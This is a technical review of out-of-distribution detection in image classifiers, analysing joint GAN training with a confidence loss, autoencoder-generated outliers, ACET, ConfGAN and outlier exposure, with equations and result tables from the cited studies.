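The expression in brackets is convex in u, so for a given average of u the total is lowest when u is the same everywhere. The expression also falls as u rises, so the minimum has the largest possible average. The average of u over the data cannot exceed 1/K, because the generated distribution has total probability 1. The minimum is therefore at u = 1/K for every real image, which means $p_G = p_{in}$, so copying the data is the global optimum at β = 1.

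Other values of β change the ranking. This table adds a generator that copies only a quarter of the data, with samples four times as dense there:

| β | Copies all the data | Copies a quarter of the data | Stays off the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.39 |

At β = 2, the top of the range that Lee and colleagues searched, the generator scores better on the objective by ignoring three quarters of the data, which is a form of mode collapse. The best classifier's confidence on the quarter that the generator copies is then only 0.20.

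No further increase in β makes it optimal for the generator to stay off the data. If a generator copies a tenth of the data, the classifier can avoid the penalty entirely by giving flat predictions on that tenth. The total is then at most 1.28 for any β. The calculation does not give the global optimum for values of β other than 1, or for images with ambiguous labels.

The ideal objective also does not reward samples for being near the boundary, since every generator that stays off the data scores 1.39, however close its samples are to the data. Lee and colleagues expected the GAN loss to be high for distant samples and so to keep the generator close. That works only if the limits of a real network prevent the discriminator from perfectly separating nearby samples from real images.

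### Why the starting point matters

Training updates the generator using the gradient from the current classifier and discriminator, not by comparing these totals, so a classifier that is already confident on the data can keep the generated samples away from the data.

A generated sample that lies off the data, where the discriminator's output D is near 0 and the classifier's prediction is flat, adds about 0 to the generator's loss. A copy of a real image adds log(1 − D) plus the KL penalty. At β = 1 with ten classes, the copy gives a higher loss than the off-data sample if the classifier's confidence on it exceeds 0.66 when D is 0.5, 0.95 when D is 0.9, or 0.996 when D is 0.99.

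A classifier that has finished training on the data, with a typical confidence of 0.999, would therefore push the generator's samples away from the data in all three cases, whereas an untrained classifier would not. If the samples reach the data before the classifier becomes confident, they keep its confidence low, and a classifier with low confidence does not push them away.

Even a generator that copies the data is at equilibrium only if the discriminator's output D stays below 0.21 everywhere off the data. With D at 0.5 on the data, each copied image contributes −0.69 + 0.45 = −0.24 to the generator's loss, and a sample off the data with a flat prediction would contribute less if D there were above 0.21. But once the generator has left those regions, they contain no training samples to keep D low. If D is too high somewhere, generated samples can move there until the discriminator lowers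 its output, so the movement can resemble the cycles of the Dirac-GAN.

This dependence on the starting point helps explain why Lee and colleagues' results, which used a pretrained classifier, looked better than results from training from scratch. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports a trial without pretraining on two Gaussian classes in the plane. The samples ended up near the data but had little variety, so these small networks did not reach the ideal optimum of copying the data either. The samples also did not improve detection.

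Lee and colleagues' calibration results give a hint about larger ones. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The jointly trained SVHN classifier had an expected calibration error of 5.13% and an accuracy of about 94%. Its average confidence on test images must therefore have been at least 88%, because the calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

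If the generator copied all the data, the formula for the best classifier would allow such high confidence only for β below about 0.15. For CIFAR-10, where the calibration error was 14.62%, the same reasoning gives an average confidence of at least 66% and a β of at most about 0.6. The paper does not report the β values used. If they were above these limits, training did not end with the generator copying all the data.

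### A discriminator that is too strong

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed why a better discriminator gives the generator less accurate guidance, although in theory its guidance should be more accurate. A generator that turns 100 noise values into an image with 3,072 values can reach only a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions in image space. Real images probably occupy a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over more than a negligible part, because the slightest random shift misaligns them.

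A perfect discriminator therefore exists, with an output of 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones. Its output is also constant around almost every image, so it gives the generator no gradient to follow. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of log 2 however close the two surfaces are. In the ideal joint game, the objective has the same total of 1.39 for all such generators, whether they produce good boundary samples or noise.

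Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the gradient for a discriminator that is only nearly perfect. If its values and slopes together differ from those of the perfect one by less than ε, then

$$\big\| \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] \big\| < M\, \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where the gradient is with respect to the generator's parameters, and M limits how strongly the samples respond to those parameters. With M = 1, an error of 0.1 allows a gradient of at most 0.11, and an error of 0.01 at most 0.0101.

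In one experiment, a DCGAN was trained for 1, 10 and 25 epochs. Each time, the generator was then frozen and a new discriminator was trained from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. The generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps.

Algorithm 1 uses this same log(1 − D) loss for the generator. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, almost all of the generator's gradient comes from the classifier's KL penalty. This gradient moves samples to where the classifier's predictions are closer to uniform, but the discriminator no longer keeps them near the data. Where the predictions are already uniform, the KL gradient vanishes too, and the samples stop moving.

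Training the generator to maximise log D instead, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, prevents the gradient from vanishing but causes other problems. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an optimal discriminator, this update follows the gradient of

$$KL(p_G \,\|\, p_{in}) - 2\, JS(p_G, p_{in})$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its negative sign pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises samples that are improbable as real data, but costs the generator very little if it misses part of the data. For a boundary generator this is the wrong way round, since boundary samples are improbable by design and should be varied.

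The updates also become erratic. If the discriminator's values and slopes have independent random errors, each component of the update has infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledged that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates visibly lowered image quality.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (2023) adjusts the generator and discriminator losses separately, but its version of the log(1 − D) loss still gives small gradients for samples far from the data.

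### A discriminator that is too weak

Limiting the discriminator's capacity keeps its gradients useful but weakens its control over the generator. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered a generator that has memorised m real images and outputs them at random. They proved that a discriminator with p parameters can hardly distinguish this generator from the full data distribution if

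$$m \ge \frac{c\, p\, \Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the largest advantage the discriminator can gain, and c is a constant. The loss takes values between −Δ and Δ. $L$ limits how quickly the discriminator changes with its parameters, and $L_\phi$ limits how quickly the loss changes with its input. The result holds with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−p</sup> over the choice of images. It requires a bounded loss, so the usual logarithm needs a small adjustment near zero.

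Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the number of images is p/ε², which is 100 million for a million parameters and ε = 0.1. More real data does not help the discriminator, because its capacity is the limit. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of images needed to deceive the discriminator. It does not cover a generator that produces only a few hundred different images, which a discriminator of this size might detect.

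Lee and colleagues cited this work to support their suggestion that an ordinary GAN produces a few boundary samples. The theorem does not support this, because the memorised images in it are all real. The generator can therefore deceive the discriminator without producing any boundary samples.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the conflict in terms of the set of functions the discriminator can represent. If this set is small enough, a match on the training images carries over to the underlying distribution, whatever the size of the generator. But to detect every difference between two distributions, the set must be rich enough that combinations of its functions can approximate any bounded continuous function.

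### How large should the generator be?

A generator with too little capacity produces poor outliers. If it can make only blurred images, the classifier learns to give flat predictions on blur, which is easy and does little to prepare it for sharp photographs of unfamiliar objects. The classifier also trains repeatedly on the same part of the boundary if the generator can make only a few kinds of image.

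A larger generator can make an equilibrium possible. Arora and colleagues proved that, again ignoring constants and logarithms, a mixture of about p/ε² generators can reach an approximate equilibrium against a discriminator with p parameters, meaning that neither side can gain more than ε by changing alone. They also combined the mixture into a single network with one extra layer and about p²/ε² parameters. For a million-parameter discriminator and ε = 0.1, that would be about 100 trillion parameters.

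At this equilibrium, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so it cannot distinguish the generator's samples from real data. An ordinary GAN aims for this, but in joint training it lowers the classifier's confidence on real images. More capacity improves the variety of the samples only until the generator can reproduce the data. Beyond that point, the KL penalty has to keep the samples away from the data, and at β = 1 even the ideal penalty is too weak to do so.

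### What a small classifier gives up

In the ideal formula, the penalty never changes which class has the highest probability, because the ideal classifier's prediction can vary independently at every point. A small classifier lacks this flexibility, so making its prediction flat in one place can reduce its accuracy in another.

Suppose class A lies at −1 on a line, class B at 1, and a training outlier at 3. A linear classifier computes h(x) = wx + b and chooses B if h is positive. A flat prediction at 3, with equal probabilities for A and B, requires h(3) = 0. Then h must either be zero everywhere, which separates nothing, or change sign at 3, which puts A and B in the same class because both lie to the left of 3. In practice, minimizing the loss produces a compromise between correct labels and a flat prediction at the outlier.

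Adding one ReLU unit solves the problem:

$$h(x) = x - 1.5 \max(0,\, x - 1)$$

This function is −1 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the outlier. Multiplying it by 10 makes the classifier confident on both classes and keeps its prediction flat at the outlier. But h continues to fall beyond the outlier, and at x = 21 it is −9, which gives class A a probability of 99.99%. A classifier with enough capacity to fit the outliers may therefore still make confident predictions beyond them. Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks would suggest the same.

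Lee and colleagues expected deep networks to be expressive enough to avoid losing accuracy. Their published accuracies for joint training without the pull-away term, 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and 93.81% on SVHN, show no meaningful loss. When they trained AlexNet with real outliers, accuracy rose from 92.14% to 93.77% on SVHN but fell from 76.58% to 76.18% on CIFAR-10.

Other researchers have since claimed that joint training harms classification accuracy. Lee and colleagues' figures do not show such harm, but the figures come from only two datasets of small images, and Lee and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. The linear example suggests that either result is possible, depending on the size of the classifier and how close the outliers lie to the data.

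### Instability on road images

The most detailed practical account of these problems is *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020), a paper on self-driving cars. Nitsch and colleagues applied joint training to images of single objects cut out of road scenes. They used four classes from KITTI at 192 by 256 pixels and ten from nuScenes at 128 by 128. Lee and colleagues had used images of 32 by 32 pixels.

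Nitsch and colleagues kept the VGG-13 classifier but redesigned the other two networks "due to stability issues encountered during training on automotive datasets". They did not describe what went wrong. Their changes were as follows:

- The discriminator has only two convolutional layers, with larger filters of 5 by 5 pixels. They thought that larger filters might suit the larger images.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, replaces batch normalisation in the discriminator because it performed better in their trials.
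- The generator has an additional fully connected layer, which made it train faster, and also uses 5 by 5 filters.

Based on the published layer sizes, the new discriminator has about 0.6 million weights for KITTI images, compared with about 2.6 million in the one Lee and colleagues described for MNIST. The redesign weakened the discriminator relative to the generator, which fits Arjovsky and Bottou's diagnosis. However, the redesign does not test that diagnosis, because Nitsch and colleagues changed several things at once and reported no results for the original design.

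Their losses also differ from Lee and colleagues'. The generator maximises log D, and the KL penalty has a fixed weight of 1, with no tuning on OOD images. The paper also writes the penalty in the opposite direction, as KL(P ‖ U), which cannot exceed log K, or 1.39 for the four KITTI classes.

If the code follows these formulas, confident classifier predictions are no longer enough on their own to push the generator away from a sample. A copied real image with D = 0.5 contributes at most 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 to the generator's loss. Any sample with D below 0.125 contributes more, even if the classifier's prediction on it is uniform.

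As OOD inputs, Nitsch and colleagues used the ImageNet test set, which may include some cars and other known objects. They computed four scores for each network, including the usual softmax confidence and the cosine similarity between an input's logits and the average logits of its predicted class. The table gives accuracy on the known classes and, for these two scores, AUPR-in, the area under the precision–recall curve with ID as the positive group:

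| Dataset and training | Accuracy | AUPR-in, softmax confidence | AUPR-in, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cross-entropy only | 94.09% | 62.14% | 81.34% |
| KITTI, joint training | 93.30% | 78.95% | 89.86% |
| nuScenes, cross-entropy only | 88.56% | 64.52% | 88.82% |
| nuScenes, joint training | 88.85% | 74.97% | 91.51% |

Joint training improved detection on both datasets, whether the score was softmax confidence or cosine similarity. Classification accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points on KITTI and rose by 0.29 on nuScenes, so any harm was small. But switching to cosine similarity helped more than joint training did. On both datasets, an ordinary classifier with cosine similarity had a higher AUPR-in than a jointly trained one with softmax confidence. On nuScenes, joint training added only 2.7 points with cosine similarity.

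Nitsch and colleagues also reported detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the best threshold, but it is hard to interpret. Three detectors scored exactly 84.61% on KITTI, which may be the share of OOD images in the test. If so, a detector could get that score by rejecting every image.

None of this gives a rule for the relative sizes of the three networks, and a limited literature search found no controlled study that varies them in joint training. In the closest experiment it found, which used ordinary GANs, Arora and colleagues compared DCGANs on CIFAR-10 by Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable, varied images and is 11.24 for real ones. The standard network scored 7.16, a version with five times as many parameters scored 7.34, and a mixture of five generators and five discriminators scored 7.72. How the extra capacity was arranged therefore mattered more than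 how much was added, but the experiment did not vary the balance between generator and discriminator.

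## Tests of coverage and the turn to real outliers, 2018 to 2022

In two or three dimensions, a plot shows whether the generated samples surround the data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues at the University of Waterloo made such plots in 2019 and found gaps. Other researchers changed what the generator was trained to produce, or replaced generated outliers with real images.

### Gaps along the boundary

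In April 2019, the Waterloo group's *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* tested the joint confidence loss on two classes in the plane. The classes were Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD, so ideal boundary samples would form two rings, each with a radius slightly above 3.

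Unlike Lee and colleagues, Vernekar and colleagues did not start with a pretrained classifier. The generated samples lay close to the data but covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. A second test in October 2019, with two classes on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, had the same result.

The coverage tests suggested that the loss moves samples to places where the classifier is unsure but doesn't require them to cover all such places. This follows because, with the classifier and discriminator fixed, the generator's loss is an average over its samples. If one point on a ring has the lowest loss, the generator minimises the average by putting every sample there. The samples spread out only if the discriminator learns to recognise that point and drives them elsewhere, which may leave it uncovered.

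The evidence consists of plots, with no measure of how much of the boundary the samples covered. A failed search for good settings also doesn't prove that none exist. Vernekar and colleagues expected coverage to be even harder in higher dimensions, which is plausible, but they tested only two and three dimensions.

### Why nearby outliers may not be enough

Vernekar and colleagues also tested whether better coverage would solve the problem. They replaced the GAN's samples with training outliers that they placed close to the two classes, then tested the classifier on points from a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis. After training with the confidence loss, the classifier was still highly confident at many points far from the data. A classifier with a reject class assigned the distant points to that class. When the training outliers came from the whole square, both classifiers worked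 well.

In Lee and colleagues' toy problem, by contrast, the confidence loss had kept predictions uncertain across a square of the same size. Their outliers filled a smaller square around the data, while those of Vernekar and colleagues stayed close to the classes. How far the uncertainty spreads may therefore depend on where the outliers lie.

Vernekar and colleagues used a theorem by Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks to explain why the classifier is confident far from the training data. The confidence loss makes the logits equal at the outliers, but far beyond them each logit changes at its own constant rate, and one eventually exceeds the rest. Confidence therefore approaches 1 unless several logits tie for the largest slope, which the training does not enforce.

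The theorem does not determine which class becomes the most probable far from the data. If the reject class's logit grows fastest in every direction away from the data, the probability of that class tends to 1, as outlier detection requires.

For example, suppose that class A is at −1 on a line, class B is at 1, and the training outliers are at −3 and 3. Classes A and B have the logits −5x and 5x, and the reject class has the logit 10|x| − 10, which two ReLU units can compute. At x = 1, the probability of B is 99.3%. At x = 3, the probability of the reject class is 99.3%, and its lead keeps growing further out.

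But training might find a different solution. A reject logit that stays at 20 from x = 3 onwards fits the outlier there just as well, but class B's logit overtakes it at x = 4. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the desired solution, and argued that it becomes more likely as the outliers follow the boundary more closely.

Hein and colleagues had written that a reject option would not detect these distant inputs. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs does miss them, because their confidence is high, but a reject class with its own trained logit might detect them. Hein and colleagues thought the remedy would have to be a different architecture. They proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point, gives nearly uniform predictions far from the data.

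Results on real images have mostly favoured the confidence loss over a reject class. Lee and colleagues found that a reject class did worse, as did Hendrycks and colleagues, who used real outliers. Vernekar and colleagues replied that Lee and colleagues' generated samples may not have followed the boundary well enough for a reject class to work. They added that when the outliers are not limited to the edge of the data, as with Hendrycks and colleagues' varied real images, the ReLU argument is no reason to prefer either method.

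Vernekar and colleagues conceded that the argument does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. But they pointed out that a network can become overconfident even on bounded inputs, as theirs did inside the square.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Hein and colleagues tested how much training can reduce overconfidence within the valid pixel range. Besides training on noise outliers, they tried a stronger method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). It first searches around each noise image z for the most confidently classified image u, and penalises the confidence there:

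$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{out}}\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \log P_\theta(k \mid u)\Big]$$

The search can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with "altered noise" meaning noise images after a similar but longer search at test time:

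| Training | Confidence on noise | Confidence on altered noise | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| With noise outliers | 10.0% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 86.4% |
| ACET | 10.0% | 11.2% | 98.1% | 85.8% |

After training on noise outliers, the classifier gives every class about the same probability on noise but is almost certain of its predictions on images very close to noise. ACET prevents most of this overconfidence. Neither method improved detection of LSUN classrooms, which are photographs like the CIFAR-10 images.

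ACET also weakens the ReLU argument for images. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images and moved them back into the valid range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave 99.9% of them more than 95% confidence, but only 3.4% received that much after ACET. On MNIST the share fell from 98.7% to zero, though on SVHN it was still 50.2%. The theorem still held outside the valid range, where the ACET-trained MNIST classifier became 99.9% confident once the noise was multiplied by a median factor of 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, compared with 1.5 after ordinary training.

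In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018), Sricharan and Srivastava introduced ConfGAN. It uses the same terms as the joint confidence loss, but the generator maximises the total instead of minimising it. This moves samples to where the classifier is confident and the discriminator's output is low, and the classifier then learns to give flat predictions on them. Because the samples need not stay at the edge of the data, they can correct the classifier further from the data.

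With this change, the generator and discriminator no longer compete. The discriminator lowers its output on generated samples, and the generator moves them to where the output is already low. The generator now competes with the classifier, and this conflict can produce the cycle of forgotten regions described earlier. Sricharan and Srivastava did not report a test for such cycles.

In practice, the classifier minimised KL(U ‖ P), which gives stronger gradients towards the uniform distribution, while the generator maximised KL(P ‖ U). The two networks therefore did not share one objective, so Lee and colleagues' convergence argument does not apply.

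Sricharan and Srivastava first trained both kinds of GAN on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The joint method generated whole characters, while ConfGAN generated sharp but incomplete pieces of characters. When the OOD inputs were clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, ConfGAN performed almost as well as a classifier trained with Fashion-MNIST images as outliers, and clearly better than the joint method.

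They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. ConfGAN's AUROC was on average about 12% higher than the joint method's, but they did not say whether this means percentage points. The other results are only in charts. The weight β was 0.1 in this experiment. If the joint method used the same weight, its penalty may have been too weak to keep realistic images from being the generator's optimal output, and the joint method would then be a poor baseline.

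### Outliers from an autoencoder

In October 2019, the Waterloo group's *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* proposed a way to cover the boundary without a GAN. The method assumes that real images lie on a thin, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, with a separate part for each class. If the data lay along an arc in the plane, the method would place outliers on both sides of the arc and just past its two ends.

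The method first trains a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a pair of networks that each take the class label as an extra input. The encoder h compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder g turns a code back into an image. For MNIST, an image has 784 pixels and a code has 8 numbers.

To move off the manifold, the method computes how the decoded image responds to small changes in the code:

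$$J(x) = \frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z = h(x)}$$

For MNIST, J(x) is a 784 × 8 matrix. Its columns span the directions along the manifold, and the remaining 776 dimensions are perpendicular to it. The method picks a random unit vector v among these perpendicular directions, so that $J(x)^\top v = 0$, and adds a multiple of it to the real image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v, \qquad \beta \text{ uniform between } 0.1 \text{ and } 1$$

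Here β is a step length, not the weight of a loss term. A step of length 1 changes the 784 pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 0.036, so these outliers are very close to real images. Most of the change is in the background pixels, which vary little in the real data. The method generates outliers from every training image, so it cannot collapse to a few kinds of sample as a GAN can.

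Outliers on the manifold come from the codes. For each class, the method fits a Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ to the codes of the training images, then draws new codes evenly from the surface of an ellipsoid:

$$(z - \hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z - \hat\mu) = r^2$$

The radius r is chosen so that the ellipsoid contains the eight-number codes of 95% of the training images. If the codes were exactly Gaussian, r would be about 3.9. The decoder turns the new codes into images, which tend to be digits with unusual strokes. The other 5% of the training images lie further out than these outliers, so the boundary does not cleanly separate real images from outliers.

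Finally, a new classifier trains on the real classes plus a reject class that contains both sets of outliers. The detector's score is usually the probability of the reject class. The table gives FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs:

| ID data | OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Joint confidence loss | CVAE outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
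| MNIST | NotMNIST (printed letters) | 13.1% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

The CVAE outliers did far better than the joint method in most of these tests. But on MNIST the joint method was also worse than ordinary training, so part of the gap comes from its poor performance. The CVAE outliers did not help at all when the unfamiliar inputs were the digits 5 to 9, written in the same style as the familiar ones. Classification accuracy barely changed, falling from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

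Vernekar and colleagues used NotMNIST to choose their settings for MNIST, so the 0.0% on NotMNIST is not an independent result. They used EMNIST in the same way for Fashion-MNIST. They did not retune their own method for each of the other test sets, but they did retune two competing detectors for each one, ODIN and a detector based on distances between features.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. The joint method uses GAN samples with the confidence loss, and the new one uses CVAE samples with a reject class, so either change could explain the improvement. Testing GAN samples with a reject class and CVAE samples with the confidence loss would separate the two effects.

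Vernekar and colleagues used the 776 perpendicular directions as a rough measure of how many outliers each training image would need for full coverage. They found that a few were enough for good detection, but they tested only greyscale images and left colour photographs to future work.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues took a different approach in December 2018. Their method, outlier exposure, trains on a large and varied collection of real data in the hope that the classifier learns general cues for unfamiliarity. For a classifier, the loss is

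$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{out}}[H(U, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))]$$

where H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. Expanding it gives

$$H(U, P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log P_k = KL(U \,\|\, P) + \log K$$

The term log K is constant, so this is Lee and colleagues' confidence loss with λ in place of β. The methods differ in their outliers. Lee and colleagues had tried images of house numbers, noise and a few sets of photographs, while Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.

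For their CIFAR-10 experiments, they removed the CIFAR images from this collection, trained a classifier normally, then fine-tuned it with outliers for 10 epochs at λ = 0.5. They detected OOD inputs by thresholding the classifier's confidence. They counted OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector correctly flags 95% of the OOD images.

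On average over eight kinds of OOD input, FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Classification error rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with the outliers from the start took longer but lowered FPR95 to 6.15% and classification error to 4.26%. Outlier exposure also worked for text, where it cut the false alarm rate for a classifier of newsgroup messages from 42.4% to 4.9% when the detector was set to catch 90% of unfamiliar texts.

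The averages hide large differences between test sets, however. The next table again gives FPR95 as the share of familiar images wrongly flagged:

| Classifier | OOD inputs | Before outlier exposure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 38.7% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

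In the last two rows, the new classes closely resemble the familiar ones, and outlier exposure barely changed the results. Real outliers thus had the same weakness as Hein and colleagues' noise, but they improved detection over a much wider range of inputs.

### The direct comparison with GAN samples

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a classifier and a GAN together with Lee and colleagues' published code. They used a Wide Residual Network, a more modern architecture than VGG-13, and averaged the results over all test sets. They then fine-tuned the jointly trained classifier with real outliers:

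| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| Joint training with a GAN | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Joint training, then outlier exposure | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN raised AUROC by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but made FPR95 worse by 5.0. One metric can improve while the other worsens because AUROC averages over all pairs of inputs, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the unfamiliar images that are hardest to detect. The generated samples may have lowered the classifier's confidence on many unfamiliar images but left it high on a few. Gaps in the samples' coverage of the boundary could cause this, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not examine where the samples lay.

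This result is much less favourable to joint training than Lee and colleagues' experiments, but the two papers tuned their methods differently. Lee and colleagues tuned a separate network for each OOD dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues used the code's default settings and tested a single network on all of them, which is closer to real use. However, the default settings may not suit a different architecture, so the table does not show how well a carefully tuned GAN could do.

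Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ for their own method without using images from the test sets. They validated it on uniform noise and on altered training images, such as averages of two images, images cut into 16 shuffled pieces, and images with inverted colours. Tuning a GAN on the same artificial outliers would make the comparison fairer.

The experiment also gave outlier exposure much more information, because a web collection contains photographs of many things that are absent from CIFAR-10, the GAN's only training data. Where such a collection exists, the practical conclusion still holds that downloading outliers is simpler and works much better than generating them with a GAN. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test the GAN on text or on their larger images because DCGANs could not generate these reliably.

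### Which real outliers help?

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. When they used 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes but only to 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images, rather than all of them, barely changed detection. Noisy copies of the training images were poor outliers because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

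Their results only partly support Lee and colleagues' preference for nearby outliers. For text, editing the outliers to look more like the familiar data improved detection a lot, because the classifier could no longer rely on superficial differences. But when they gave more weight to the outliers hardest for the classifier, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs and slightly worsened on noise. A classifier trained on house numbers also learned to reject emojis and icons after exposure to natural photographs, which resemble neither.

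*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a test of generated images designed to be close to CIFAR-100. The outliers were either these images, SVHN or CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet was an independent test set. The paper presents the results as evidence for using nearby generated images, so the success of outlier exposure did not settle the case against synthetic outliers.

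Vernekar and colleagues objected that outlier exposure works only if a finite set of outliers can roughly represent everything outside the data, which is impossible in an unbounded space. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that what the classifier learns from their outliers carries over to unseen kinds of input, not that the outliers cover the space. Their experiments support this for many kinds of input but not for close neighbours of the known classes. The objection also applies to boundary samples, because they are finite in number and the classifier must extrapolate beyond them.

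### A few outlier images can be enough

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, studied how many real outliers are necessary. Their main task was anomaly detection with a single familiar class. If that class is aeroplanes, for example, every other class in the dataset counts as anomalous at test time. They trained an ordinary two-class network to separate the familiar class from random images of other things, none of which came from the anomalous classes.

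On 30 ImageNet classes, the best earlier method, which used no outliers, averaged 91.6% AUROC. The two-class network reached 97.7% with the full set of outliers, and about 256 random outliers were enough to beat the earlier method. This is surprising because 256 points cannot come close to filling an image space. In a low-dimensional problem, a two-class network trained with so few outliers would usually classify most of the space as familiar.

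Liznerski and colleagues compared this network with a hypersphere classifier, which learns to map familiar images close to a central point and outliers away from it. The hypersphere classifier did better with very few outliers, up to about 8 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. With more, the two-class network was slightly ahead.

With one well-chosen outlier image per class, the hypersphere classifier reached 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. But Liznerski and colleagues found these images with a search that used the test results, so nobody could choose them this way in practice. The two-class network's AUROC ranged from 75.5% with the best single image to 26.3%, far below chance, with the worst. Outliers with colours similar to the familiar images were often among the worst, which suggests that nearby outliers can be a poor choice when there are only a few.

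The task also differs from detection with a K-class classifier because there are no labels for the classifier to learn, and one familiar class is much less varied than ten. The networks needed more outliers when Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as familiar, which is closer to the usual OOD problem.

Random photographs do not help everywhere. On MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing defects such as damaged screws, the two-class network had an AUROC of about 66%, compared with about 99% for the best specialised method, and adding more photographs made little difference. The network cannot learn the difference between an intact screw and a scratched one from pictures of unrelated things such as cats. Suitable real outliers can be scarce in such fields, and Liznerski and colleagues note that several strong methods use synthetic ones.

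They also tried CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Without further training, CLIP compared each image with "a photo of a" followed by the name of the familiar class, and with "a photo of something". It reached 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes, but only 59.0% on MNIST. They cautioned that a pretrained network's training data may have included the supposedly unfamiliar classes, although earlier checks for overlap had found little effect on CLIP's accuracy.

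### Later benchmarks

Overlap is also a problem for outlier exposure. Removing the test images from the training outliers does not remove other images of the same classes. If both the training outliers and the test set include sofas, the classifier has effectively learned to recognise one of the unfamiliar classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, reported this flaw in the first version of their own benchmark, where the overlap had turned detection into an ordinary supervised problem.

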